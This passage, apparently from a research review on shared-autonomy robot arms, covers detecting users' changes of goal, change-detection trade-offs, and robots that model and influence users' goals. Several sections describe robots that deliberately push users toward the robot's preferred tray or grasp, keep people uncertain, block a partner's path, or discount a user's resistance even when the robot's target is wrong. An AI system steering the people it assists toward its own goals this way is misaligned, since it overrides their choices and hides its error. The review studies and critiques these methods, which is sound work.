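The robot prefers actions with high totals, so it fetches the fruit, which helps with any recipe the user might be making. Each action can be done only once, so this also leaves the user with the steps that reveal their recipe. The robot plans three steps ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each step and adding up the totals for its own turns only. It takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. If it counted the user's turns too, it would steer the user towards actions that suit every recipe and reveal nothing about their goal. Here the helpful action is usually also the informative one, which leaves open whether a robot should accept a worse action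 now to learn the goal sooner.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes. A user could start with any recipe and switch to any of the other 29, giving 870 pairs of goals. They averaged the results over three trials of each pair. Of the three types of simulated user, the first never changed goals. The second changed once, at a random point, and always acted correctly for the current recipe. The third also changed once but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. They mainly compared the method with Jain and Argall's filter, adapted to the kitchen, and used two other methods, designed to draw out a fixed goal, as reference points.

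| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Steps from the switch to the first correct guess | Fewer than the other methods for both types of user who switched |
| Point in the task of the last wrong guess | About halfway when the goal never changed, level with the filter; earlier than all the others when the user switched |
| Share of steps with a correct guess | Higher than the others when the user switched |
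| Extra steps needed to finish | Few for all three types of user |

Any method that makes a lucky guess scores too well on the first measure, so Ghose and colleagues also recorded the last wrong guess. For scale, a recipe pair without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average, and a robot that did everything wrong could double that.

These results are good evidence that sorting past actions by relevance helps when recipes overlap, but they don't isolate the effect of testing for a change of goal. The winning method also chose actions that helped reveal the user's goal, while the filter only observed and had a shorter memory. An experiment that gave both methods the same way of choosing actions would separate these effects. The simulated users also followed recipes closely related to those in the policy bank, and real cooks may improvise more.

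The test for a switch is all-or-nothing, so the robot treats even a single mistake as a switch if it fits no recipe. In a task of about 29 steps, the user takes about 14, so at a 10% error rate roughly three runs in four contain at least one mistake by the user. The method still did better than the others with error-prone users, probably because it keeps every earlier action that fits and so loses little when it is wrong about a switch. It can also detect a switch late. If a user abandons the smoothie while fetching yoghurt, their actions still fit the smoothie recipe until the yoghurt goes into the glass, and the robot may keep working on the smoothie until then.

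In the physical demonstration, one of the researchers cooked with a real robot and switched from making a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. They began with the same actions under each method and revealed the change with the same action at the same step. The new method ranked the parfait among its top three guesses soon after the yoghurt went into the glass, while the filter performed poorly until the last step. This shows that the method runs on a real robot, but it provides little evidence of how other people would fare, since the user knew how the system worked and the switch was scripted.

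The robot took two to five seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable in a kitchen but far too slow for steering an arm. In the kitchen, a robot that has missed the user's change of goal can waste steps but can't stop the user from picking up a glass. With a shared arm, detecting the change is useful only if the user's inputs can move the arm towards the new goal.

### When none of the user's inputs leads to the new goal

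Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, found that a user can completely lose the ability to redirect the robot. Their system is meant to let people control an arm with many joints using a joystick that moves along only one or two axes. It learns from demonstrations what each joystick input means, and the meaning depends on the robot's belief about the goal. In one task, there are two coffee cups and the user can press only left or right. While the robot is unsure which cup the user wants, left and right choose between the cups. Once it is confident, they choose how to grasp the likely cup, anywhere from the top to the side.

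Interpreting inputs according to the goal the robot infers makes efficient use of a simple joystick until the user changes their mind. Once the robot is confident that the user wants the first cup, left and right both adjust the grasp on that cup, and neither moves the arm to the other one. The robot updates its belief from the motion each input produces, so if every available motion belongs to the first cup, the user can't provide evidence for the second. A filter that expected switches would probably not help, because the user would still have no input that means "the other cup".

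Assistance can also make it harder for the user to change goals. Jeon and colleagues blend the user's motion equally with a pull towards the possible goals. The pull towards each goal is weighted by the robot's belief that the user wants it, and grows with distance. They prove that the arm ends up inside a ball around the most likely goal. When the robot is certain of the goal, the ball's radius is the largest motion that the user can command. If that motion is 10 cm, the user can hold the arm at most 10 cm from the wrong cup. To move the arm away to another cup, the user needs inputs that produce large motions towards that cup even when the robot is confident that they don't want it.

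The remedy is an extra term in training. For each situation, the system scores how well the possible joystick inputs move the arm towards each goal, and turns the scores into shares p(g) that add up to one. It then minimizes

L = ‖e‖² + λ · Σ_g p(g) log p(g)

The first part is the error in reproducing the demonstrated motions. The second is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. If every input leads to the first cup, the shares are 1 and 0 and the negative entropy is zero. If the inputs are split equally between the two cups, it is about −0.69, which lowers the loss. Training therefore favours joystick mappings that keep every goal reachable. The constant λ sets how much precision in copying the demonstrations the designer will give up to keep them reachable.

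Jeon and colleagues tested the entropy term with simulated users, on a simulated arm with five joints and a real one with seven. These users deliberately headed for the wrong cup for a set number of steps, then did their best to reach the right one. The later they switched, the less able they were to get away from the wrong cup without the entropy term, but with it they could still redirect the arm. The term also helped simulated users who began with random inputs and improved as they went, since they had early mistakes to undo.

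There is less evidence from people. Ten students prepared food with the real arm and finished fastest when the learned joystick mapping was combined with the assistance. One dish took them to three bowls in turn, so they did move between goals, but in an order they knew in advance. None of the four conditions compared training with and without the entropy term, and nobody had to change goals after the robot had become confident about the first one. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) kept the aim of letting users redirect the arm and added a case study with two disabled adults who use assistive devices to eat. Both worked faster and more accurately with the learned mapping than with a conventional one that switches between modes. This supports the mapping as a whole, but the comparison did not test changes of goal either.

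### Two systems from 2026

Fu and colleagues address the case where the new goal was not on the robot's list. Their system prompts a large language model for likely next goals several times in parallel, giving it a description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected. It groups answers that mean the same thing and keeps prompting until the share of answers that occurred only once falls to 5% or less, when another answer would probably repeat an earlier one. It then discards the answers that occurred only once and gives each remaining goal a starting weight proportional to how often the model proposed it.

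The user's inputs adjust these weights until the next list arrives. Each new list gets its starting weights from the language model, so besides capping the belief at 95%, the system also drops some of the evidence it had built up for an old goal. When the robot hands back control because no goal on the list fits the inputs, it also reports this to the language model, which proposes new goals. A user who changes their mind can therefore introduce a goal that wasn't on the list, as long as the model proposes it.

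Each of the 12 participants used this system and three alternatives in three scenes with several objects and tasks. The alternatives were plain joystick control; SAPS, which steered a large pretrained robot policy and had the user say their goal aloud; and CASPER, which guessed the user's intent from their steering and, once the guess was confirmed, carried out the whole skill by itself. Participants had 90 seconds to complete each task. In the third scene, which none of the systems had been prepared for, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. Fu and colleagues' system reached 100% in that scene by the third attempt. It was about as fast and successful as plain joystick control, but users spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it.

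The study did not directly test a change of mind. Participants moved from one task to the next, so the system had to recognise a series of goals, but no trial had them abandon a task halfway. Users' comments are still relevant to redirection, since they said that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Fu and colleagues avoided the first problem by limiting the robot's share of control to 10%, which lets a user override a wrong guess at once but also limits how much the robot can help when its guess is right.

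The second system did face changes of goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* describes a robot arm that lets users feel its guess about their goal as they steer. When the robot is unsure, it adds resistance that is weakest in the direction of its guess. At half the confidence needed to leave this mode, steering against the guess meets three times as much added resistance as steering with it. When the robot is confident, it adds a springy pull instead. This pull is strongest when the user steers with the guess, and at full confidence it vanishes when the user steers directly against the guess. A user who has changed goals can feel that the robot is still guiding them toward the old one, and the added pull doesn't hold them there.

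Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the arm to grasp pieces of stationery. Each did 36 trials, 12 in each of three scenarios. They kept one goal in the first scenario, changed goals once in the second, and went back and forth in the third, for example from A to B and back to A. They did this with plain remote control, with ordinary shared autonomy, and with shared autonomy plus the guidance field, using both a game controller and a force-feedback device. They heard an audio prompt to change goals when the arm crossed an invisible line.

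Participants grasped objects faster with the guidance field than with plain remote control or ordinary shared autonomy, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. The study also measured disagreement, the difference in direction between the user's commands and the robot's. The guidance field led to significantly less disagreement than either alternative. Ordinary shared autonomy did not notably reduce disagreement compared with plain remote control, and it increased disagreement in the back-and-forth scenario.

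Both versions of shared autonomy used the same running total, without Jain and Argall's switching term, so this improvement didn't come from a better way of detecting the switch. The guidance field helped people work with a robot that was slow to change its belief, presumably because they could feel its mistake and steer more decisively. The study did not measure how long the belief took to change after each switch.

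Participants changed goals because they were told to, as they did in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), where each of five participants was redirected from one region of a room to another in one of their five trials. A prompt gives researchers the exact time of the switch, which they need to measure delay. But a person who is prompted probably turns at once, while someone who is reconsidering on their own may slow down, drift or stop, and those inputs are much harder to interpret.

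### False alarms and delay

Any of these methods can react faster by accepting weaker evidence of a switch, but will then more often react to a switch that didn't happen. Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as declaring a change before it occurs, and the aim as detecting the change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms under a set limit. Albert Shiryaev found the rule that gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. His rule keeps updating the probability that the change has happened, much as Jain and Argall's filter does, and declares a change when that probability crosses a threshold.

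*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates the problem with a noisy signal whose average shifts slightly at sample 500. The detector takes 60 samples to detect the shift, which would be one second at 60 samples a second. Making it sensitive enough to react sooner would cause a false alarm at sample 112, well before the shift.

The tray example shows how steep the exchange is. Suppose that the user pushes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and that the robot uses a simple detector called a cumulative sum. It keeps a score that starts at zero. A push away from the current goal adds one point, and a push towards it removes one, though the score never goes below zero. When the score reaches a threshold, the robot switches goals. The averages, assuming that the score is zero when the user changes their mind, are:

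| Threshold | Pushes before a false alarm | Pushes to detect a real switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 72 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 232 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 716 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 2,172 | 11.0 |

From the middle of the table on, raising the threshold by one point adds about two pushes of delay and makes false alarms about three times rarer, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A better detector can't avoid this growth. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower limit on the delay that grows with the logarithm of one over the permitted probability of a false alarm, and also with the logarithm of how long the system runs. More informative input does shorten the delay. If the user pushed the wrong way only one time in ten, the robot could use a much lower threshold without too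 many false alarms.

These figures are optimistic for a real joystick because they depend on each push being independent evidence. At 50 updates a second, half a second spent steering around a glass registers as 25 pushes away from the goal, all with the same cause. A robot that counted them as 25 independent signs of a switch would react far too quickly. This may be why Jain and Argall, as well as Fu and colleagues, average the inputs over a second or two, even though averaging adds delay.

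Systems vary widely in how readily they register a change of goal. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) compares three ways of tracking an operator's goal. In a task with a single goal, two registered no switches and the third about 210, because it kept revising its estimate of where the operator was heading. In a task with two goals, the counts were about 12, 29 and 474. Models that interpret images and text have a similar weakness when they are used to infer goals. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that the goal these models rank highest often switches back and forth.

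How many false alarms a designer should accept depends on how often users change goals and how much false alarms and late detections harm them. For someone who switches once every 200 pushes, a threshold of three would produce nearly three false alarms for every real switch. A threshold of five would produce about one for every four real switches, but would take four pushes longer to detect each switch. The lower threshold does little harm if the robot has only a 10% share of control, but at 70% the user would find it hard to override the robot after either a false alarm or a late detection. Jain and Argall's arbitration reduces the harm from both mistakes by withdrawing assistance as soon as the robot's confidence drops, and helping with the new goal only after further inputs have confirmed it.

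## Modelling how the robot's actions change a user's goals and preferences

Jain and Argall's filter assumes that the user switches goals with the same small probability at every step, whatever the arm is doing. This is enough to track a user who changes their mind for their own reasons, but not to predict whether the user will abandon the left tray because the arm keeps drifting to the right. Predicting that requires a model in which what the user wants next depends on the arm's current action.

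Tian and colleagues modelled this change by treating the user as a learner. A person steering an unfamiliar robot arm gradually learns how it responds, which motions work and which tray is easier to reach, and learns much of this from how the arm moves. The researchers' method learns from recordings how users' ideas change with experience, and the robot then accounts for those changes when planning.

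### The user's internal model

Tian and colleagues represent whatever the user is still learning about as a set of numbers, θ_H, which they call the user's internal model. Its contents depend on the task:

| What the user is learning about | What θ_H contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The goal's position, or a probability for each candidate | Which tray to use |
| Preference | Weights on distance and effort | Whether to approach a cup directly or from above |
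| The robot's physics | How strongly the arm responds, and any lag | An arm that falls behind in one direction |

The user acts on θ_H as it stands at that moment. Their inputs follow the exponential model from the standard method, with β = 1 and θ_H in place of the goal. What is new is an equation for how θ_H changes:

θ_H(t+1) = f_L(θ_H(0), x(0), …, x(t+1), u_H(0), …, u_H(t))

The function f_L is the user's learning rule. It takes the user's initial internal model, every state and input so far, and the new state, and returns the user's next internal model. The robot's actions don't appear in the equation, but they affect what the user learns because they help determine the states.

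The model makes two simplifying assumptions about the user. First, the user responds to where the arm is without considering what the robot might do next. This suits people who don't notice the robot's guidance. Second, the user plans as if their current θ_H were correct, so they never move the arm just to learn about θ_H. Aronson and Short describe users who explore how an assistive system behaves, and these users would violate the second assumption.

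Earlier models of human learning in robotics fixed the learning rule in advance, for instance as Bayesian inference about goals or as a linear system for trust. Tian and colleagues instead learned the rule, f_L, from data because people don't follow any neat rule. They overestimate some things, underestimate others, and miss part of what happens when there is too much to take in.

### Learning the rule from recordings

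Nobody can measure θ_H directly, so the recordings contain only states and inputs. The method searches for the learning rule and the starting θ_H that make the recorded inputs most probable. If φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the rule, the problem is to choose φ and θ_H(0) to maximize

Σ_demonstrations Σ_t log p(u_H(t) | x(t), θ_H(t))

where each θ_H(t+1) follows from the earlier states and inputs through f_L.

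Suppose a recording shows a user pushing left, the arm drifting right for a few seconds, and the user then pushing right. The later pushes are very improbable under a rule that leaves θ_H at the left tray. They are more probable under a rule in which rightward drift makes the right tray more attractive, so the search moves towards that rule.

The difficulty is computing p(u_H | x, θ_H). Each value of θ_H implies a different way of steering, and working out the best steering for even one value normally means solving a whole planning problem. The search would have to do this at every time step of every recording, for every rule it tried. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a standard approximation from control theory, in which motion is linear and costs are quadratic:

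x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u_H(t)

r_H = −xᵀQx − u_HᵀR u_H

Here x is measured from the goal. The matrix A describes how the arm moves without input, and B describes how strongly it responds to input. Q sets the penalty for being far from the goal, and R sets the penalty for effort. The first equation leaves out the robot's contribution because the user is assumed to think that only their own input moves the arm.

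With these forms, the best input is a fixed multiple of the distance to the goal, u* = −Kx, where

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

and P solves the Riccati equation, P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q. The user's actual inputs then follow a bell curve centred on u*. The computer can find K quickly for any θ_H, and can also calculate how a small change in θ_H would change the probability of an input.

The rule f_L is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. It takes the sequence of states and inputs and predicts the next θ_H. In the tray task, it outputs the probabilities that the user assigns to the first two trays, and the third probability is one minus their sum. In the cup-reaching task, it outputs three weights.

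For each simulated task, the training data consisted of 50 demonstrations by simulated users. The starting positions and the robot's actions were random, so that the recordings would show many ways a user's internal model could change. The training never uses the true θ_H, but it is known for simulated users, so Tian and colleagues could check whether the method recovered it. In two tasks about the robot's physics, the error in the predicted θ_H fell as the fit to the recorded inputs improved over 50 rounds of training.

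### Influence without an instruction to influence

To plan with this model, the robot includes θ_H in the state. The state of the tray task becomes a pair, the position of the arm and what the user currently wants, and the robot's actions can change both. If V is the best total reward that the robot can expect from a given state, then

V(x, θ_H) = max over u_R of E[ r_R + V(x′, θ_H′) ]

where x′ and θ_H′ are the next position and the next internal model, and E averages over the user's possible inputs. A robot that gives static assistance solves the same equation with θ_H′ = θ_H.

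In the tray task, the robot's reward for a step is

r_R = −(x − θ*)ᵀQ(x − θ*) − uᵀRu − ‖u − u_H‖²

x is the arm's position, θ* is the position of the tray with room in it, and u = ½u_R + ½u_H is the motion the arm carries out. The first term penalizes distance from that tray, the second penalizes large motions, and the third penalizes departures from what the user commanded. None of the terms depends on the user's internal model, so changing the user's mind does not directly reduce the robot's penalties.

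The robot benefits indirectly from an extra push that shifts θ_H, because the shift improves every later step. While the user is steering to a full tray, the robot loses reward either way: the first term grows if it lets the arm follow the user, and the third grows if it overrides the user. Once the user wants the tray with room, the user's own inputs take the arm there and the robot has little left to correct. The planner finds the extra push by comparing V(x′, θ_H′) for different actions. For a static robot, θ_H′ is the same for every action, so the push appears to have no benefit.

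If the robot works early on to change the user's goals or preferences, it can reduce the effort needed to assist them later. Whether this reduces the total effort depends on how much effort the change takes and how much of the task remains.

Tian and colleagues also ran simulations in which the robot explicitly aimed to influence the user by teaching them how it moves. Its reward was −‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖². The first term directly penalizes any gap between the user's understanding (θ_H) and the truth (θ*), which nothing in the tray reward does.

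The robot learns its policy by trial and error on experience generated by the model, using proximal policy optimization. An exact solution would be too slow to compute because f_L is a neural network and the combined state is large.

### Trays and a cup

The Goal Influence simulation is the three-tray task, in which the user doesn't know that only one tray has room. The user is rewarded for bringing the gripper to the tray they currently want, and the robot's reward is the formula above.

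In the Preference Influence simulation, the user wants to pick up a cup and prefers to move the gripper to it in a straight line. The robot's information is that grasps from this approach tend to fail, and that moving directly above the cup and then straight down works better. Both agree on the cup, so only the preference is in dispute. The robot's reward is

r_R = −xᵀQ\*x − uᵀR\*u − ‖u − u_H‖²

where x is the position relative to the cup, and Q\* and R\* are the weights that produce the approach from above.

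A few weights can describe a path because they determine how fast each distance shrinks. Suppose that the gripper starts 30 cm to the side of the cup and 30 cm above it. The simulated arm moves 0.4 units for each unit of command. With a weight of 1 on effort, and weights on distance chosen for illustration, the best steering gives these positions:

| Step | Equal weights: to the side, above | Sideways distance weighted 10 times as much: to the side, above |
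| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 cm, 30 cm | 30 cm, 30 cm |
| 1 | 20 cm, 20 cm | 9 cm, 20 cm |
| 2 | 14 cm, 14 cm | 3 cm, 14 cm |
| 3 | 9 cm, 9 cm | 1 cm, 9 cm |

If the three weights are equal, the gripper moves in a straight line. A heavier weight on sideways distance brings it almost directly above the cup while it is still 9 cm up. The model represents a change in the user's preference as a change in these weights. Many real preferences, such as keeping clear of a glass, can't be represented with three weights, and even the approach from above is really a curve.

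The simulated users learned in one of two ways. A Bayesian learner had a belief over possible values of θ_H and updated it by Bayes' rule after seeing the arm's motion u.

A gradient learner has a single estimate and moves it a small step, of size η, in the direction that makes the observed motion more probable:

θ_H(t+1) = θ_H(t) + η ∇p(u | x, θ_H(t))

Both rules use the arm's actual motion, including the robot's contribution. The Bayesian rule is the robot's belief update from the standard method with the roles reversed. The user watches the arm and infers which tray it makes sense to want, assuming that whoever moved the arm knew the right one. Neither rule accounts for how full the trays are, so a simulated user who ends up choosing the tray with room has followed the arm and has learned nothing about the other two trays.

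Tian and colleagues compared four robots in both tasks:

| Robot | How it treats the user |
| --- | --- |
| Learning Assist | Plans with the learning rule estimated from demonstrations |
| Oracle | Plans with the simulated user's true learning rule |
| Static Assist | Plans as if the user could not learn |
| Random | Adds random disturbances to the user's inputs |

Oracle gives the best result that a better estimate of the rule could achieve. Random tests whether just any disturbance would change the user's mind.

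In both tasks, Learning Assist put in more effort at the start, which brought the user's internal model into line with the robot's. The robot then had to assist less, and the task cost was lower. Static Assist put in too little effort early on to change what the user wanted, so the user and robot kept working against each other and the task cost mounted. Tian and colleagues write that Static Assist eventually "gives up" and carries out the user's commands unchanged.

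Both robots therefore end up making little effort. Learning Assist has nothing left to correct, while Static Assist has stopped correcting a user who may still be heading for a full tray or a failed grasp. A designer who measured only the robot's effort at the end of a run could mistake one for the other.

The published discussion of these two tasks gives no numerical results or significance tests, and it does not assess Oracle or Random separately. The comparison is clearer in the physics tasks, where the robot with the learned model did about as well as Oracle and corrected the user's understanding significantly faster than random disturbances or no intervention.

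### Why a moderate push can fail

Tian and colleagues attribute Static Assist's failure to its not accounting for the fact that users can change their minds. The Bayesian learning rule suggests why this omission does so much damage. Consider a simplified version with two trays, where only the right-hand tray has room. The arm is midway between them, and a motion of 1 to either side is ideal for the tray on that side. Suppose that a full motion to the right is about 2.7 times as likely if the right-hand tray is the correct choice, the same ratio as in the earlier tray example. If the likelihood of each motion follows a bell curve around the ideal one, the evidence is proportional to the motion, so each motion u (positive to the right) changes the user's log-odds for the right-hand tray by exactly u.

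The user starts out 80% sure they want the left tray and pushes left with a strength of 1 until they change their mind. The robot has half the control.

| Robot's push | Arm's motion | Penalty for overriding the user | User's belief in the left tray after one step | Steps until the user favours the right tray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 left | 1 left | 0 | 92% | never |
| None | 0.5 left | 0.25 | 87% | never |
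| 1 right | None | 1 | 80% | never |
| 2 right | 0.5 right | 2.25 | 71% | 3 |
| 3 right | 1 right | 4 | 60% | 2 |

If the robot pushes right exactly as hard as the right tray requires, the arm stops and the user learns nothing. If it pushes less, the arm still creeps left and the user becomes more certain of the full tray. The robot must therefore push harder than the task requires to change this user's mind.

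A static robot has no reason to cross that threshold. It is penalised for overriding the user, so it tends to compromise, which can leave the arm moving in the user's direction. As the user becomes more certain, they push left more consistently, and the robot has more input to override. Giving up may then carry the lowest total penalty for a robot that expects the disagreement to last for the rest of the task.

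The threshold depends on how control is arbitrated between the user and the robot. If the robot's share is α, it has to push harder than (1 − α)/α to move the arm right. At a share of 70%, that is about 0.43, well below the ideal motion. At the 10% share that Fu and colleagues used, it is 9, so a robot with that share could hardly influence this user through motion, deliberately or accidentally.

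Static Assist differs from the conventional systems in the earlier sections, which would have helped the user reach the full tray. It has its own target tray and treats the user's different choice as a permanent obstacle. The simulations therefore compare two ways of pursuing the robot's goal and do not test deferring to the user from the start. None of the four robots could tell the user that a tray was full. Tian and colleagues deliberately studied influence through physical action, but in a real kitchen a warning light might work better than a stronger push.

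### What changed in the study with people

The experiment with participants concerned the robot's physics and was not designed to change anyone's goals or preferences. Participants steered a seven-jointed Kinova Jaco arm by pointing a finger in front of a webcam, and had to trace a diamond by bringing the gripper to four set points on a table. Software biased the arm's movement in one of two directions, so it didn't move quite as the participant expected.

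The method first estimated a learning rule from recordings of twelve people. Ten others then took part in the test. Each steered an arm with one bias while the robot altered their inputs to teach them, and an arm with the other bias while it left their inputs unchanged. They made three runs of about a minute in each condition. The order of the conditions varied, with a practice round in between to reset their expectations.

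Since θ_H cannot be observed directly in real people, Tian and colleagues measured how far each participant's input was from the best input for that arm. Inputs were significantly closer to the best when the robot taught (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The change from the first half of the interaction to the second did not differ clearly between conditions (p = 0.098).

To teach participants about the bias, the robot exaggerated it early in a run, so the gripper strayed further from the diamond and the participant saw the problem sooner. Afterwards, these participants followed the diamond more closely than those who had learned alone, whose paths wove around it. As in the two-tray example, the robot accepted worse motion at the start because of its effect on the user.

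Participants did not notice the benefit. Teaching had no significant effect on their ratings of how well they performed (p = 0.689) or how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice. Participants may instead have learned a habit of compensating without any understanding they could report. Their inputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Participants also did not steer an arm with the same bias after the teaching ended, so the study does not show how long the effect lasted.

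The study is fairly good evidence that a planner with a learned model of the user can improve how people steer an unfamiliar arm, but it is only indirectly relevant to changes in their goals. The arm's bias is a physical fact that participants can check by moving the arm, and they have good reason to want to know it. But someone who prefers the left tray may have reasons that no motion of the arm would change.

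### When the learning rule itself changes

The function f_L is learned once and then stays fixed. But a user who has yielded to the arm several times may also learn that it pulls to the right whatever they do, and start to resist it. The transformer reads the user's whole history and could in principle represent this change, but only if the recordings were long enough to show it.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested how long influence lasts when the robot assumes a fixed response, in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Participants drove a simulated car near an autonomous one, which tried to slow them down by moving into their path. The autonomous car planned as if each driver would always give the best response to its manoeuvre. Forty-five participants took part online and chose from a menu whether to yield, while 10 took part in person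 with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the autonomous car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

The influence worked at first and then faded. By the end, online participants passed the car significantly more often and drivers in the laboratory got significantly further along the road. The drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't fully explain the change. The one exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

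Sagheb and colleagues respond by adding a second level to the model. In slightly simplified notation:

z(t+1) = g_s(x, u_R, u_H, z, φ)

φ(t+1) = g_l(x, u_R, u_H, φ)

The variable z describes the user's current strategy or target, much like θ_H, and φ is the rule by which the user responds to the robot. Both change. If a car repeatedly cuts in front of a cautious driver, z may stay cautious for the first few encounters, but φ may shift until the same manoeuvre makes the driver accelerate. The robot cannot observe either variable, so it maintains a belief about both and plans for their effect on later encounters. Methods that treat φ as constant are special cases of this framework.

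One of the simulations is close to the tray task. A simulated person repeatedly reaches for one of three objects, and the robot earns a reward when it reaches for the same one. The person chooses each target by a rule, such as moving to the object left of the last one, and the rule can change. Over 100 interactions with each of 50 simulated people, the two-level robot got the person to choose the object nearest the robot significantly more often than a robot that modelled only z did. That choice was better for the robot, but nothing in the simulation made it better for the person.

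The two-level approach also influenced real people for longer. Twenty participants drove alongside three versions of the autonomous car, 60 times each. They made less progress with the two-level version than with the older method, with or without added random noise, and they had fewer collisions at the intersection. In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone, which backed away from them less often when it used a simplified version of the two-level method.

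The simplified version worked by keeping people uncertain. Its objective rewarded uncertainty about what the drone was trying to do, so the drone alternated at random between yielding early and yielding late. Participants in the driving study likewise found the two-level car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own behaviour more. Unpredictability may be useful when two vehicles compete for a gap, but it would be a serious drawback in a shared arm, because a user who can't predict the arm can't tell whether it has correctly inferred what they want. Each participant in these studies also had full control of their own body or car, so the results don't show how fast influence fades when the robot's pull acts on the same arm that the user is steering.

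### How much data a model of the user needs

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network requires a lot of human data and may fail for people unlike those in its training data. They used one average rule for everyone, based on 12 people who all had technical backgrounds. Someone with a tremor, or years of practice on an assistive arm, may learn quite differently.

The content of the recordings matters as well as their number. In the simulations, the robot acted at random during the demonstrations, so the training data included users' responses to many kinds of intervention. The 12 people steered without assistance, so the network learned only how people adapt to the arm's own physics. It still predicted their reactions to deliberate exaggeration well enough to help. Changes in goals may be harder to predict, because a recording of someone steering alone can't show whether they would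 yield to a robot that pulls them toward a different goal.

The method also has trouble with users who don't fit the steering model. If someone plans only a moment ahead, their inputs will differ from those of the noisily rational user the model assumes, and training will adjust the learning rule to account for the difference. The robot would then plan to correct a change of mind that never happened. Tian and colleagues warn that this could lead it to influence people in unintended ways.

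In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an algorithm on recordings of pairs of people playing a cooperative cooking game. The players didn't have to be trying to influence each other. One recording might show a player leaving a plate on the counter, and another might show a player picking up a nearby plate. The algorithm can combine the two to learn that putting a plate beside someone may get them to serve the soup.

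Their system also estimates the partner's underlying strategy. If it blocks a player's way to the onions for long enough, it can then stop, and the player may keep choosing tomatoes. The system learns to plan this influence on a preference without a hand-written rule for how people change their minds. Blocking someone in a game loses a few points, but an assistive arm that did the same would prevent a disabled user from reaching what they want.

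Later work on teaching avoids using a model of learning. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, taught people to drive a simulated race car. Their method compares how well a student handles each part of the track with and without assistance. The student first practises the skill that improves most with assistance, on the theory that it is just within reach. In a study with 50 people, students who received this coaching improved more overall than those who practised alone.

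This works for skills because lap times and smoothness measure the student's performance directly. It would be harder to apply to goals, because a user's movements may not show what they want. For example, a user whose arm reaches the right tray with assistance and the left tray without it may still want the left one.

### When the robot has the wrong goal

The scheme assumes that θ*, the robot's version of the right answer, is correct. *AToM* (2025), a paper on predicting people's movements around robots over long periods, objects to models in which a robot corrects a teleoperator's understanding. These models assume that the person's internal model has a true value to approach, but the paper holds that no true human model exists.

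The objection is weak for the robot's physics, because whether an arm lags to one side is a fact that an operator can get wrong. It is stronger for preferences. A straight path to the cup may fail more often and still suit a user who finds it easier to follow. The tray task is somewhere in between, because the fullness of the tray is a fact, but the user might be happy to empty it first.

The simulated users can be led to a wrong θ* as easily as to a correct one. Suppose that, in the two-tray table, the left tray has room and the right one is full, but a sensor fault makes the robot believe the opposite. A push of 2 to the right still changes the user's mind in three steps, because the user's learning rule responds only to the arm's motion, which is the same whether the robot is correct or mistaken.

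The user's resistance doesn't make the robot reconsider either. A push to the left would change a conventional robot's belief about the goal, but the planner of Tian and colleagues treats it only as a sign that the user hasn't yet adopted the robot's view, because θ* is a constant. A user who has noticed something that the sensors missed can't convey it by steering. A designer could replace the constant with a belief over possible values of θ* and update it from the user's inputs, so that persistent disagreement would count against the robot's view. The planner would then need a way to distinguish a better-informed user from one who is slow to learn.

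A robot can also use its influence to find out what the user wants before it tries to change anything. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for states in which people with different goals would do different things next. They score each state by adding up the disagreement between the predicted actions for every pair of goals:

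M(x) = Σ_{i<j} D(p(u | x, g_i), p(u | x, g_j))

where D is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At the near edge of the table, users who want either tray would push forward, and M is low. Directly between the trays, one user pushes left and the other right, and M is high. The robot plans a few steps ahead to bring the person to such a state, balancing this against progress on the task. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, the method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives.

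This robot influences what the person does next but assumes that their goal stays constant. *I've Changed My Mind*, published a year earlier by the same researchers, had allowed for changes of goal. If the goal does change here, the robot could misread the result of its own influence. A user who reaches the middle of the table and then goes right may have wanted the right tray all along, or may have started to want it because of the way the arm brought them there.

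## Calculating when early effort pays for itself

A robot that tries to change a user's goal makes the effort immediately and benefits later, if at all. In the simulations of Tian and colleagues, the benefit outweighed the effort. A small example with made-up numbers shows what this result depends on.

### An illustrative example

The sum has two parts, assistance cost and influence effort. Assistance cost is the cost of helping the user with their current goal and preferences. Influence effort is the cost of actions taken to change that goal or those preferences, beyond what the immediate task needs.

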